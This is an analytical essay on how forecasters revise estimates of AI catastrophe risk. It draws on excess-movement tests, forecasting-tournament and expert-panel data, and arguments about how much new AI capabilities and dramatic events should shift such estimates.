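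If a person whose estimate of AI risk is 20% overreacts equally to good and bad news, her estimate will tend to rise even though she has no leaning towards pessimism, because bad news can raise it by 60 points and good news can lower it by less than 20. A steady rise from a low estimate may therefore come from taking each week's news too seriously.

Forgetting the reasons for an earlier estimate can distort a new one more than overreacting to new evidence. In one of their simulations, people who gave their earlier beliefs 15% too little weight moved their estimates 66% too much, while people who gave new evidence 15% too much weight moved theirs only 16% too much. Someone who no longer remembers why she once said 5% is liable to give that estimate too little weight.

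Checking a forecaster's calibration would not reveal that she forgets everything but the latest signal. If she interprets that signal correctly, events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, so she is perfectly calibrated. But her estimate keeps jumping about, and she never becomes surer.

### How real forecasters did

Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 volunteers, who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and were encouraged to revise their forecasts whenever they liked. The forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and 64% of the forecasters individually showed excess movement. Random reporting errors could explain the excess only if they had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecaster at 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin think is implausibly large.

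Excess movement was also a stable personal trait. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23. Many had made only a few forecasts, which makes their individual scores unreliable. Among those who had made more forecasts than average, the correlation was 0.71.

That stability matters for AI risk because nobody has hundreds of resolved forecasts about AI catastrophe, but a person may have hundreds about elections, wars or AI benchmarks. If she habitually revises those forecasts too much, we have some reason to expect her to do the same with her P(doom). However, the tournament did not test whether the habit carries over to a subject as frightening as extinction.

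### One person's record

Suppose that a commentator has put AI catastrophe at 5, 10, 20, 10, 25 and 15% in six successive years. The movement is:

0.05² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.055

Over five changes to her estimate, her uncertainty rose from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The uncertainty reduction is therefore −0.08, and the excess movement is 0.055 + 0.08 = 0.135.

Her apparent failure could be luck, because the equality holds only on average and any single record can depart from it. Augenblick and Rabin give a simple bound on how much movement luck can plausibly explain. Movement is never negative, and its average cannot exceed the uncertainty a person starts with, here 0.0475. If she had more than a 5% chance of a movement of 0.95, those cases alone would push the average above 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. So we can reject the idea that she is rational, at the usual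 95% level of confidence, only if her movement reaches 0.95. Hers is about a seventeenth of that. To reach 0.95, she would have to go from 5% to 25% and back about twelve times.

This bound rests on the same reasoning as the 1/x ceiling on large rises. The ceiling applies only to how high a credence climbs, but a person who swings back and forth without climbing far can still exceed this bound. Both are very lenient. For someone who starts at 50%, the simple bound is a movement of 5. Augenblick and Rabin prove a limit of about 2.07, and their calculations suggest that the true limit is near 1.31. Our commentator would not exceed even a much tighter bound.

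Two thirds of her excess of 0.135 comes from her having ended higher than she started, which could be the right response to a bad few years. Had she gone from 5% to 15% in a single step, her excess would still have been 0.09. If the record were reversed, so that she started at 15% and went through 25, 10, 20 and 10 to end at 5%, she would have wobbled just as much, but her uncertainty would have fallen by 0.08 and her excess would be −0.025. By this measure, she would then have moved slightly too little rather than too much.

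We can say even less about someone whose estimate moves only in small steps. Suppose an observer gives a politician a 50% chance of getting through a long campaign without a ruinous gaffe. Each day without one raises her estimate slightly, and if he never slips, she will gradually reach certainty without having made a mistake. An estimate of AI risk before a fixed deadline can shrink in the same way as the years pass, so a smooth record is not a sign of stubbornness.

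### Pooling many records

Augenblick and Rabin get a more powerful test by taking every change in a large set of records, calculating the excess for each, and checking whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. The size of the changes matters as well as their number. A campaign with a thousand quiet days, for example, produces nearly a thousand tiny changes, all in the same direction, and an ordinary statistical test would wrongly indicate that the observer is biased. Based on simulations, their rule of thumb is to use the averaged test only when the movement across all the records adds up to at least 3, which would take 55 records like our commentator's.

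Finding 55 people with a published P(doom) would not be enough, however, because they all follow the same news about the same question. If AI progresses surprisingly fast and everyone rightly goes from 5% to 15%, each person will show excess movement, and together they will look like overwhelming proof of irrationality. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for shared news in their geopolitical data by treating forecasts of the same event as related. Good and bad surprises can balance out across their 291 events, but AI catastrophe is a single event however many people forecast it.

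The test also cannot detect a mistake in a step that begins at exactly 50%, because 1 − 2p is then zero. A person who ignores half the news will pass if she handles the other half properly, and so will someone who revises consistently within a mistaken picture of AI. Opposite errors at different times can cancel, as Augenblick and Rabin found in sports betting markets, where prices moved too much in response to news early in a game and too little later.

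### Separating random variation from information

We can know that someone's estimate moves too much without knowing why. Some of the movement may be random, as when Paul Christiano gives different numbers on different days. The most direct way to measure this is to ask a person the same question twice within a few days when nothing relevant has happened. Suppose our commentator's paired answers typically differ by 4 points. Random variation then contributes about 0.04² = 0.0016 to each squared change, or 0.008 over her five changes. That is about a seventh of her total movement, and the rest needs another explanation.

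Asking a person for her estimate a second time has two weaknesses. She may remember her first answer and repeat it, which hides how much her estimate varies, so it helps to ask the question among others. An influence that lasts for weeks, such as a low mood or a new circle of friends, will also affect both answers equally. Re-asking can therefore remove momentary noise from a record, but the changes that remain may come from mood as easily as from evidence.

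*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the sources of error by comparing forecasts with what happened. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in someone's forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the variation that doesn't.

They too explain the difference with two coin tosses. A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss puts the chance of two heads at 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one, and also says 50% or 0%. Over many rounds their forecasts have the same average and vary by the same amount, but the informed forecaster says 50% before every pair of heads, while the misled one does so only half the time. A forecaster who hears no result but wrongly thinks the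 coin has a 60% chance of landing heads is biased, and will say 36% instead of 25%.

If we saw only one round and did not know which toss each forecaster had heard about, we could not tell the informed forecaster from the misled one. Satopää and colleagues say it is arguably impossible to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event. With simulated data, their model's estimates became steadily more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200, and the real comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions. A record of P(doom)s covers one unresolved question, so the model cannot be applied to it directly.

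The method can still show which kind of error is common among forecasters. Satopää and colleagues applied it to forecasts from the same geopolitical tournament, made thirty days before each question closed. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. For ordinary forecasters, eliminating noise would have cut the error by about 50%, and eliminating bias or supplying the missing information would each have cut it by roughly 25%. Training in probability, which the organisers had designed to reduce bias, helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Even the superforecasters seem to owe their high accuracy more to low noise than to unusual skill at interpreting the news.

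Random error can also be mistaken for bias. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) models people as reasoning by the rules of probability but making random errors when they search their memories, and shows that these errors can systematically distort their estimates. Its experiments combined people's estimates in ways that should cancel the distortions, and the results followed the rules closely. If unreliable recall might explain a pattern in someone's estimates, we should therefore be slow to take it as a sign that they lean towards fear or complacency.

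### Why good forecasters move in small steps

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined how accurate forecasters revise their estimates. They studied 515 people who had worked alone in the tournament, on 481 questions. The average forecaster revised their initial estimate once, by 20 points. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, gave about five estimates per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. Among those working alone, people who made frequent, small revisions had about a third less error than people who made rare, large ones.

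Atanasov and colleagues found that people's revision habits were very stable. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and compared them. The correlation between the halves was 0.98 for how often people revised and 0.79 for how far they moved. Accuracy was less consistent, at 0.75. They suggest using revision habits to identify good forecasters on questions that will not resolve for a long time, which is the case with AI risk.

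They also ran the movement test. People who typically changed their estimates by less than 19 points at a time had an average excess of only 0.006 per question, close to what Bayes' rule requires. Those who made larger changes had an average excess of 0.074.

Making smaller revisions does not in itself make a forecaster more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated forecasts with every revision shrunk by up to 30%, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Enlarging the revisions by 20 to 30% improved accuracy very slightly. Forecasters who made small revisions did well mainly because their first estimates were good and needed little correction. Frequent revisers started no better than others but improved as they followed the news. A commentator who keeps her P(doom) within a narrow range to look careful will not make it more accurate by doing so.

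A single large jump doesn't show poor judgement either. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to fields where big shifts are common, such as clinical trials, in which a drug's prospects can change in a day. AI may be such a field, since one new model can settle a question people had argued about for years. A step of a given size is also a larger proportional change near the bottom of the scale. A rise of 10 percentage points would have been a modest revision in the tournament, but it triples a P(doom) of 5%.

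### A panel that answered twice

Individual records of P(doom) are short and irregular, and the estimates in them often answer different questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids some of these problems by sending forecasting questions every month to AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. It collects their reasons along with their forecasts.

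In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They assigned probabilities to the levels of statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. LEAP repeated the question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by 0.07.

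These averages combine moves in both directions. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. If those shares apply to the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. If each of those 69 moves had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than one time in five, so the large moves alone are weak evidence of a common trend.

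The averages are much stronger evidence. If the individual changes roughly follow a bell curve and 26% of them are larger than one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9 of a level. Independent random changes of that size would shift the average of 264 people by only about 0.06. The average actually rose by at least 0.20, so something many panelists had in common probably caused the rise, and most of it probably came from people who moved less than one level.

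The panelists could have been responding to nine months of news about AI, a change of mood in their profession, or other people's forecasts, since all of these reach many panelists at once. The public's smaller rise doesn't show which of these was responsible, because experts see more of the evidence and also have more contact with each other. Some panelists may have come to read the scale differently. The question was also about the size of AI's impact, good or bad. Someone who goes from level 8 to level 9 may expect cures for most diseases, so these figures can't be used as forecasts of catastrophe.

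The movement test would need more than the average levels. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational person, unless we also know how uncertain she was. Someone who thinks that outcomes in the billions are possible can rationally move her expected value back and forth between 0 and 1 many times. But LEAP asks for a probability for each level, so a researcher could treat each level as a separate claim and add up the movement and the uncertainty reduction. It would still be a problem that the panelists share the same news.

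A better way to find out why people changed their estimates is to compare the size of each person's change with how much events should have surprised her. LEAP allows this comparison because it also asks for forecasts that resolve soon. In the eighth wave, panelists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes. A panelist who had expected 2 hours by December has much more to learn from this result than one who had expected 6. If the people whom events surprise most then change their long-range forecasts most, that would suggest they are responding to evidence. If everyone's forecasts change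 by the same amount regardless of what they had predicted, mood or the influence of other people becomes a more likely explanation.

### Asking different people each time

Most reports that "experts have become more worried" or "timelines have shortened" rest on repeated surveys of different people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes two large surveys of AI researchers, conducted a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. These shifts are much larger than any in the LEAP comparison, but they are changes in a group's answer, and individual researchers may not have changed their minds.

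A change in who responds can move a median especially easily. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers in a survey put AI catastrophe at 2% and the other 40 put it at 20%. The median is 2%. A year later a different hundred respond, of whom 45 say 2% and 55 say 20%. The median is now 20%, a tenfold rise, though perhaps nobody in the field has changed their mind. The mean has risen only from 9.2% to 11.9%. This could happen if young researchers joined the field, or if worried people became more willing to answer surveys about AI.

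Repeated surveys can also hide real changes in individual estimates if they draw a new sample each time. If LEAP had done this for its eighth wave, it could have found the same small rise in the average without revealing that one participant in nine had moved down by more than a level. Different ways of asking about the same kind of AI can also shift the median date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year change between the surveys. This matters less where the wording stays the same. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction as the surveys, which further reduces the concern.

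Panels have their own problems. People drop out, and those who stay may be the most interested in AI. Panelists may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to be consistent, or become better forecasters through practice and so no longer resemble the colleagues they are supposed to represent. Asking a fresh sample the same question at the same time would show how far the panelists' answers had drifted from those of their colleagues.

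## How far a new AI capability should move a risk estimate

A long record of a person's estimates can suggest that she revises too much, but it can't show how far she should have moved in response to a particular piece of news. News about AI is often capability evidence, which is an observation about what AI systems can do rather than how they behave or how well people control them. For example, someone might raise her P(doom) after a model passes a hard exam, finishes a longer programming task or proves a theorem.

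An AI's proof of a theorem does no direct harm, so it should affect a person's estimate of catastrophic risk only through her other beliefs. The result may make her expect faster progress in AI, which she may think makes catastrophe more likely. To judge her revision, we need to know how much the result should have surprised her, what it implies about the pace of progress, and how much more dangerous she thinks a fast pace would be. Evidence usually weakens with each inference, so a result that astonishes mathematicians may justify only a modest change in an estimate of risk.

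### How surprising the result was

As in the GPT-6 example, a result can multiply a person's risk estimate by at most 1 divided by the probability she had given that result. People misremember what they expected, so the best measure of their surprise is a forecast they wrote down beforehand.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected such forecasts in 2022 from 169 experts and superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Some were about AI's scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives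 the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the largest factor by which that result could multiply the risk estimate of someone who shared the group's forecast.

| Result | Experts' forecast | Superforecasters' forecast | Largest rise, experts | Largest rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 4.7× | 10.8× |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 4× | 13.9× |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.3× | 5× |
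| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 11.6× | 43.5× |

Hardly anyone should raise their estimate as far as these limits allow. A superforecaster could multiply her estimate by 43 after the Olympiad result only if she had thought a catastrophe could not happen unless AI won gold by then. She also can't multiply the limits for different results together. If AI had already beaten her forecasts on MATH and MMLU, she should have raised her forecast for the Olympiad, so the gold medal should have surprised her less.

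Superforecasters gave lower estimates of AI risk than the experts, and their larger surprise does not necessarily discredit those estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared individuals, it found almost no correlation between their accuracy on the short-run questions, which covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI, and their views on long-run risk.

Some forecasters anticipated much of AI's progress in 2025. Around the start of that year, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to predict year-end scores on several benchmarks. The respondents were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. According to Epoch AI's review of the forecasts, their median prediction for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their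 predictions were too high for a test of software repairs (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for one of cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They also expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Many participants also gave a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. The typical participant therefore had little to revise after the FrontierMath result, but more after the revenue figures.

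Progress over the following year also exceeded what most bullish forecasters had predicted. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to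 one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Someone who had relied on the superforecasters should therefore have revised their views a great deal after that year's news, while someone who had believed the company heads had almost nothing to revise. If both raised their P(doom) by the same amount, at least one of them was probably responding to something other than the results.

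Forecasts that AI failed to beat are also evidence. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. Anyone who raises her risk estimate each time AI sets a new record, but ignores the forecasts that proved correct, will overstate how wrong she was.

### What the result says about pace

A surprising result is evidence of rapid progress only if it is more likely when progress is rapid than when it is slow. Suppose a person gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. She thinks a certain benchmark score is 90% likely if progress is rapid and 15% likely if it is slow, so she gives the score a 30% chance overall. If a model achieves it, the likelihood ratio is 6, and her odds on rapid progress should rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. If she had thought the score 70% likely even under slow progress, her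 estimate should rise only from 20% to 24%.

Todd's explanation of his own errors fits this pattern. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often placed his forecasts about halfway between the two. The results that followed were much more likely under the faster trend. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Once he had adopted the faster trend, another result consistent with it should have changed his forecasts very little, however impressive it looked.

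When someone calls a result a sign of acceleration, we can apply the same check and ask whether it lies above the trend in earlier results. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. People easily misread exponential trends. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who dismisses the rise from 2% to 4% as trivial will be surprised three doublings later, when the score is 32%, even though the pace has not changed.

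Benchmarks may also be a poor measure of the kind of progress that matters for catastrophe. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster gains on FrontierMath than people who expected them later. Across all the benchmarks related to AI research, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results of 2025 gave little reason to prefer either view. A person can expect scores to climb quickly and still think machines able to do most work are decades away, because she considers the tests a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Revenue is a different kind of evidence, because customers pay for what they can use. It rose faster than even the survey's bullish respondents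 had expected.

### What pace says about catastrophe

The LEAP panel has estimated how much a faster pace of AI progress would add to the risk. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists gave the probability of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the estimate that assumes neither scenario from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

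| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Neither assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

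These figures limit what news about pace can do. Suppose that only the two scenarios are possible and that a person gives rapid progress a probability of w. Her estimate for 2050 is:

risk = w × 5% + (1 − w) × 1% = 1% + w × 4%

If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance (w = 20%), her estimate of the risk is 1.8%. If a run of strong results raises w to 60%, her estimate rises to 3.4%, so tripling w not quite doubles it. If she becomes certain of rapid progress, her estimate reaches 5%, the highest that news about pace alone can take it. If it rises to 10% after the launch of a new model, she must have changed her mind about something else as well.

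The benchmark score in the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 6 for rapid progress. Its ratio for catastrophe by 2050 is only about 1.9, because rapid progress usually ends without a catastrophe and slow progress sometimes ends with one.

Estimates can rise further for people who see more danger in AI. Someone who puts the risk at 10% under slow progress and 40% under rapid progress would go from 16% to 28% on the same news. That is a rise of 12 points, compared with 1.6 for the person with the LEAP experts' figures. Both are responding correctly to the same evidence, and both estimates have slightly less than doubled. We therefore can't identify an overreaction from the number of points alone.

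The calculation is a simplification because the 1% and the 5% are medians over many experts, and no single expert need hold both. The unconditional estimate of 2% by 2050 implies a 25% chance of rapid progress, close to the 23% that the average expert gave the rapid scenario in the panel's first wave, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The unconditional estimate of 5% by 2100 implies a 37.5% chance. The two chances should match, since the scenarios describe 2030 in every row, but medians do not combine as consistently as one person's probabilities should.

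In that first wave the average expert gave the slow scenario 28%, which leaves about half for a scenario between slow and rapid. (Each percentage is the chance that a scenario would match reality better than the others, not that it would come true in full.) A middle scenario with a risk between 1% and 5% would change the size of each update but not the 5% maximum. A more serious problem is that "rapid" covers a wide range. A person might put the risk at 3% if AI barely meets the description by 2030 and at 15% if it goes far beyond it. News about pace alone could then take her estimate past 5% if it showed progress at the extreme end.

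The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford preferred to exchanges of P(doom), measures the same link in smaller steps. It collects forecasts from the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and allows only one model per family. At the launch in September 2026, two came from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1). Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline forecast is the median of the four.

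On 10 September AIRO put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The models repeat their forecasts every week, so published figures vary, and Harford's figure for 2050 was a little lower. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, which is some reason to take these numbers seriously, but that benchmark could not test forecasts of catastrophe.

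To link capability to risk, each model predicts the top score on the index six months ahead, then re-estimates the risk assuming the score turns out higher or lower than expected. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which by its forecast AI had a one in four chance of exceeding, the risk forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would take an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%. On the LEAP experts' figures for 2030, the risk estimate would rise by the same proportion if the chance of rapid progress went from about 24% to 38%. So a result somewhat better than expected justifies raising the risk estimate by less than half, and by the average rule a disappointing result should lower it.

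### When a capability changes the danger itself

A person whose estimate has gone past her ceiling can reply that the event changed her view of danger as well as pace. If an AI system proves able to design a pathogen, she may decide that rapid progress is more dangerous than she had thought. Suppose the news doubles her conditional estimates of the risk, to 2% without rapid progress and 10% with it, and raises her estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Her overall estimate then goes from 1.8% to 6.8%. The reply is legitimate, but she should be able to explain why that capability makes a given pace of progress more dangerous.

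In biology, experts have estimated how much a particular AI capability would change the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI were to match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. An expert who had given these answers would have been right to raise her estimate severalfold when she learned of o3's result.

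The rise in risk also depends on how people respond to the capability. Experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get round their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The same capability could therefore justify raising a risk estimate fourfold or by only a third.

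A high score on a written test may also fail to carry over to the laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the laboratory work involved in rebuilding a virus. Only 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result, and their median forecast for the AI group was 27%. After seeing the results, 65 of them again estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

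The forecasters had been wrong by a factor of five about the trial, and they changed their risk estimate by about a third. That is consistent with their answer about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the others succeeded, their median estimate for the outbreak would be 0.7%. Outbreaks depend on many things besides novices' laboratory skills, including whether anyone wants to cause one.

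A new AI capability can be very surprising and still barely change a person's estimate of risk. In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, depending on whether various events happened before 2030. One event was AI solving novel mathematical problems, which the median worried participant thought 10% likely and the median sceptic 20%. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group's median was slightly lower if it happened (20%) than if it didn't (23.75%).

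AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Participants had spent at most ten minutes on each of these forecasts and may not have thought the question through. Still, any who have since raised their estimates sharply and cite the mathematics should explain what they see in it now that they missed in 2023.

Other capabilities mattered much more to the sceptics. Their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But learning whether evaluators had found this would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the two camps, even though it was one of the most informative questions that Rosenberg and colleagues found.

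These conditional estimates cover everything an event would suggest about the world, not just its direct effects. For example, strict government rules on AI may reduce the danger, but their passage may also mean that AI has become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered in this broader sense. That makes the answers less useful for deciding which events to bring about, but more useful for checking a revision, because a person who learns of an event also learns whatever it implies.

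### Why people misjudge the strength of evidence

A person may reason correctly from capability to risk and still misjudge how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of its strength. They therefore treat it as closer to medium strength than it is, overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence.

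In one experiment, 500 people saw a card and estimated whether it came from a green deck, which had more spades than diamonds, or a purple deck, which had more diamonds than spades. If the decks are split 51 to 49, a spade favors the green deck by a likelihood ratio of 51/49, or about 1.04, and should barely change anyone's estimate. Participants acted as if very weak signals were twice as strong as they were. When the decks were more lopsided than 60 to 40, a ratio of 1.5, they underreacted. Earlier experiments of this kind had only used splits of at least 60 to 40, and psychologists had concluded that people generally underreact.

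In their model, the strength S of a signal is the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The strength that people perceive is on average:

perceived strength = k × S^β, with β between 0 and 1

To see what this could do to an estimate of AI risk, suppose that β is 0.75, a value chosen only for illustration, and that people judge a ratio of 1.5 correctly. Someone who starts at 5% would then respond as follows:

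| True likelihood ratio | Ratio she perceives | Where she should go | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 17% | 13% |
| 19 | 6 | 50% | 24% |

Her error on one weak item is too small to notice, but the errors accumulate. Twenty independent items that all point towards danger, each with a true likelihood ratio of 1.05, should raise her estimate from 5% to about 12%, but she would end up near 22%. A person who follows AI news every day can therefore become far too worried through small changes, and then respond too little to an important result.

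Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern outside the card game. They asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning before and after it scored. The fans overreacted to baskets early in the game, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the final quarter. The researchers also examined over 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and about twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in such markets, so they compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty fell. Prices moved too much when the outcome was still far off and new information was weak evidence about it. In the options market, the excess had vanished or reversed by the last two weeks before the options expired.

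These findings suggest that people will usually overreact to weekly news about AI risk, because most of it is weak evidence about an outcome as distant as a catastrophe by 2050. But the theory assumes that people know whether a piece of news should raise or lower their estimate, and in AI risk they may not, as the worried participants' answer about mathematics illustrates. Strong evidence doesn't always produce underreaction either. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The forecasters overreacted slightly, but their forecasts still became more accurate.

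### Dramatic events and warnings that fail

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people learn too much from single shocking events. His main example is whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. Someone evenly split between thinking the chance of a lab-leak pandemic is 33% per decade and thinking it is 10% has an overall estimate of about 21%. If Covid was a leak, her confidence in the higher rate rises from 50% to 76%, and her estimate for the next decade rises to 27.5%. If it was not, her confidence in the higher rate falls to 42% and her estimate to 20%. Alexander argues that it hardly matters whether Covid was a leak, because anyone frightened enough by 27.5% to ban dangerous research should find 20% frightening too.

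The change is small partly because Alexander chose two theories that are fairly close. Someone undecided between rates of 40% and 1% would raise their estimate from about 20% to 39% after one leak. People's theories about AI can be even further apart, so his small numbers may not apply to them.

Alexander accepts that some events call for a large revision, such as one that exposes a flaw in a person's whole picture, or one she had thought so unlikely that a single case proves her wrong. The Millennium Prize result was that kind of event for researchers who had expected it in the 2050s, at least as evidence about pace, but not for anyone who had expected it within two years. Alexander also argues that dramatic events help people act together, because everyone can see that everyone else has noticed. Public alarm may therefore rise sharply after an event that has changed few people's estimates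 of the risk.

People can also become too calm when a warning does not come true. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a doctor who tells a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander sees the same mistake in people who say that the next, larger AI models don't need testing because earlier ones worried safety researchers and proved harmless.

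A failed warning should count for more when the warner said the harm was more probable. Alexander compares two theories about Vladimir Putin. In one, each new weapon the West gives to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a nuclear response, and in the other it carries none. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely, and then sees three deliveries bring no nuclear response, should lower the first theory's probability only to 48.5%. Confident warnings lose credibility much faster. Suppose you think there is a one in ten million chance that a party will end democracy if it wins, and an acquaintance says the chance is 90%. You trust her judgment as much as your own, so you average the two estimates and get about 45%. If democracy then survives three of that party's terms, your estimate should fall to about 0.09%.

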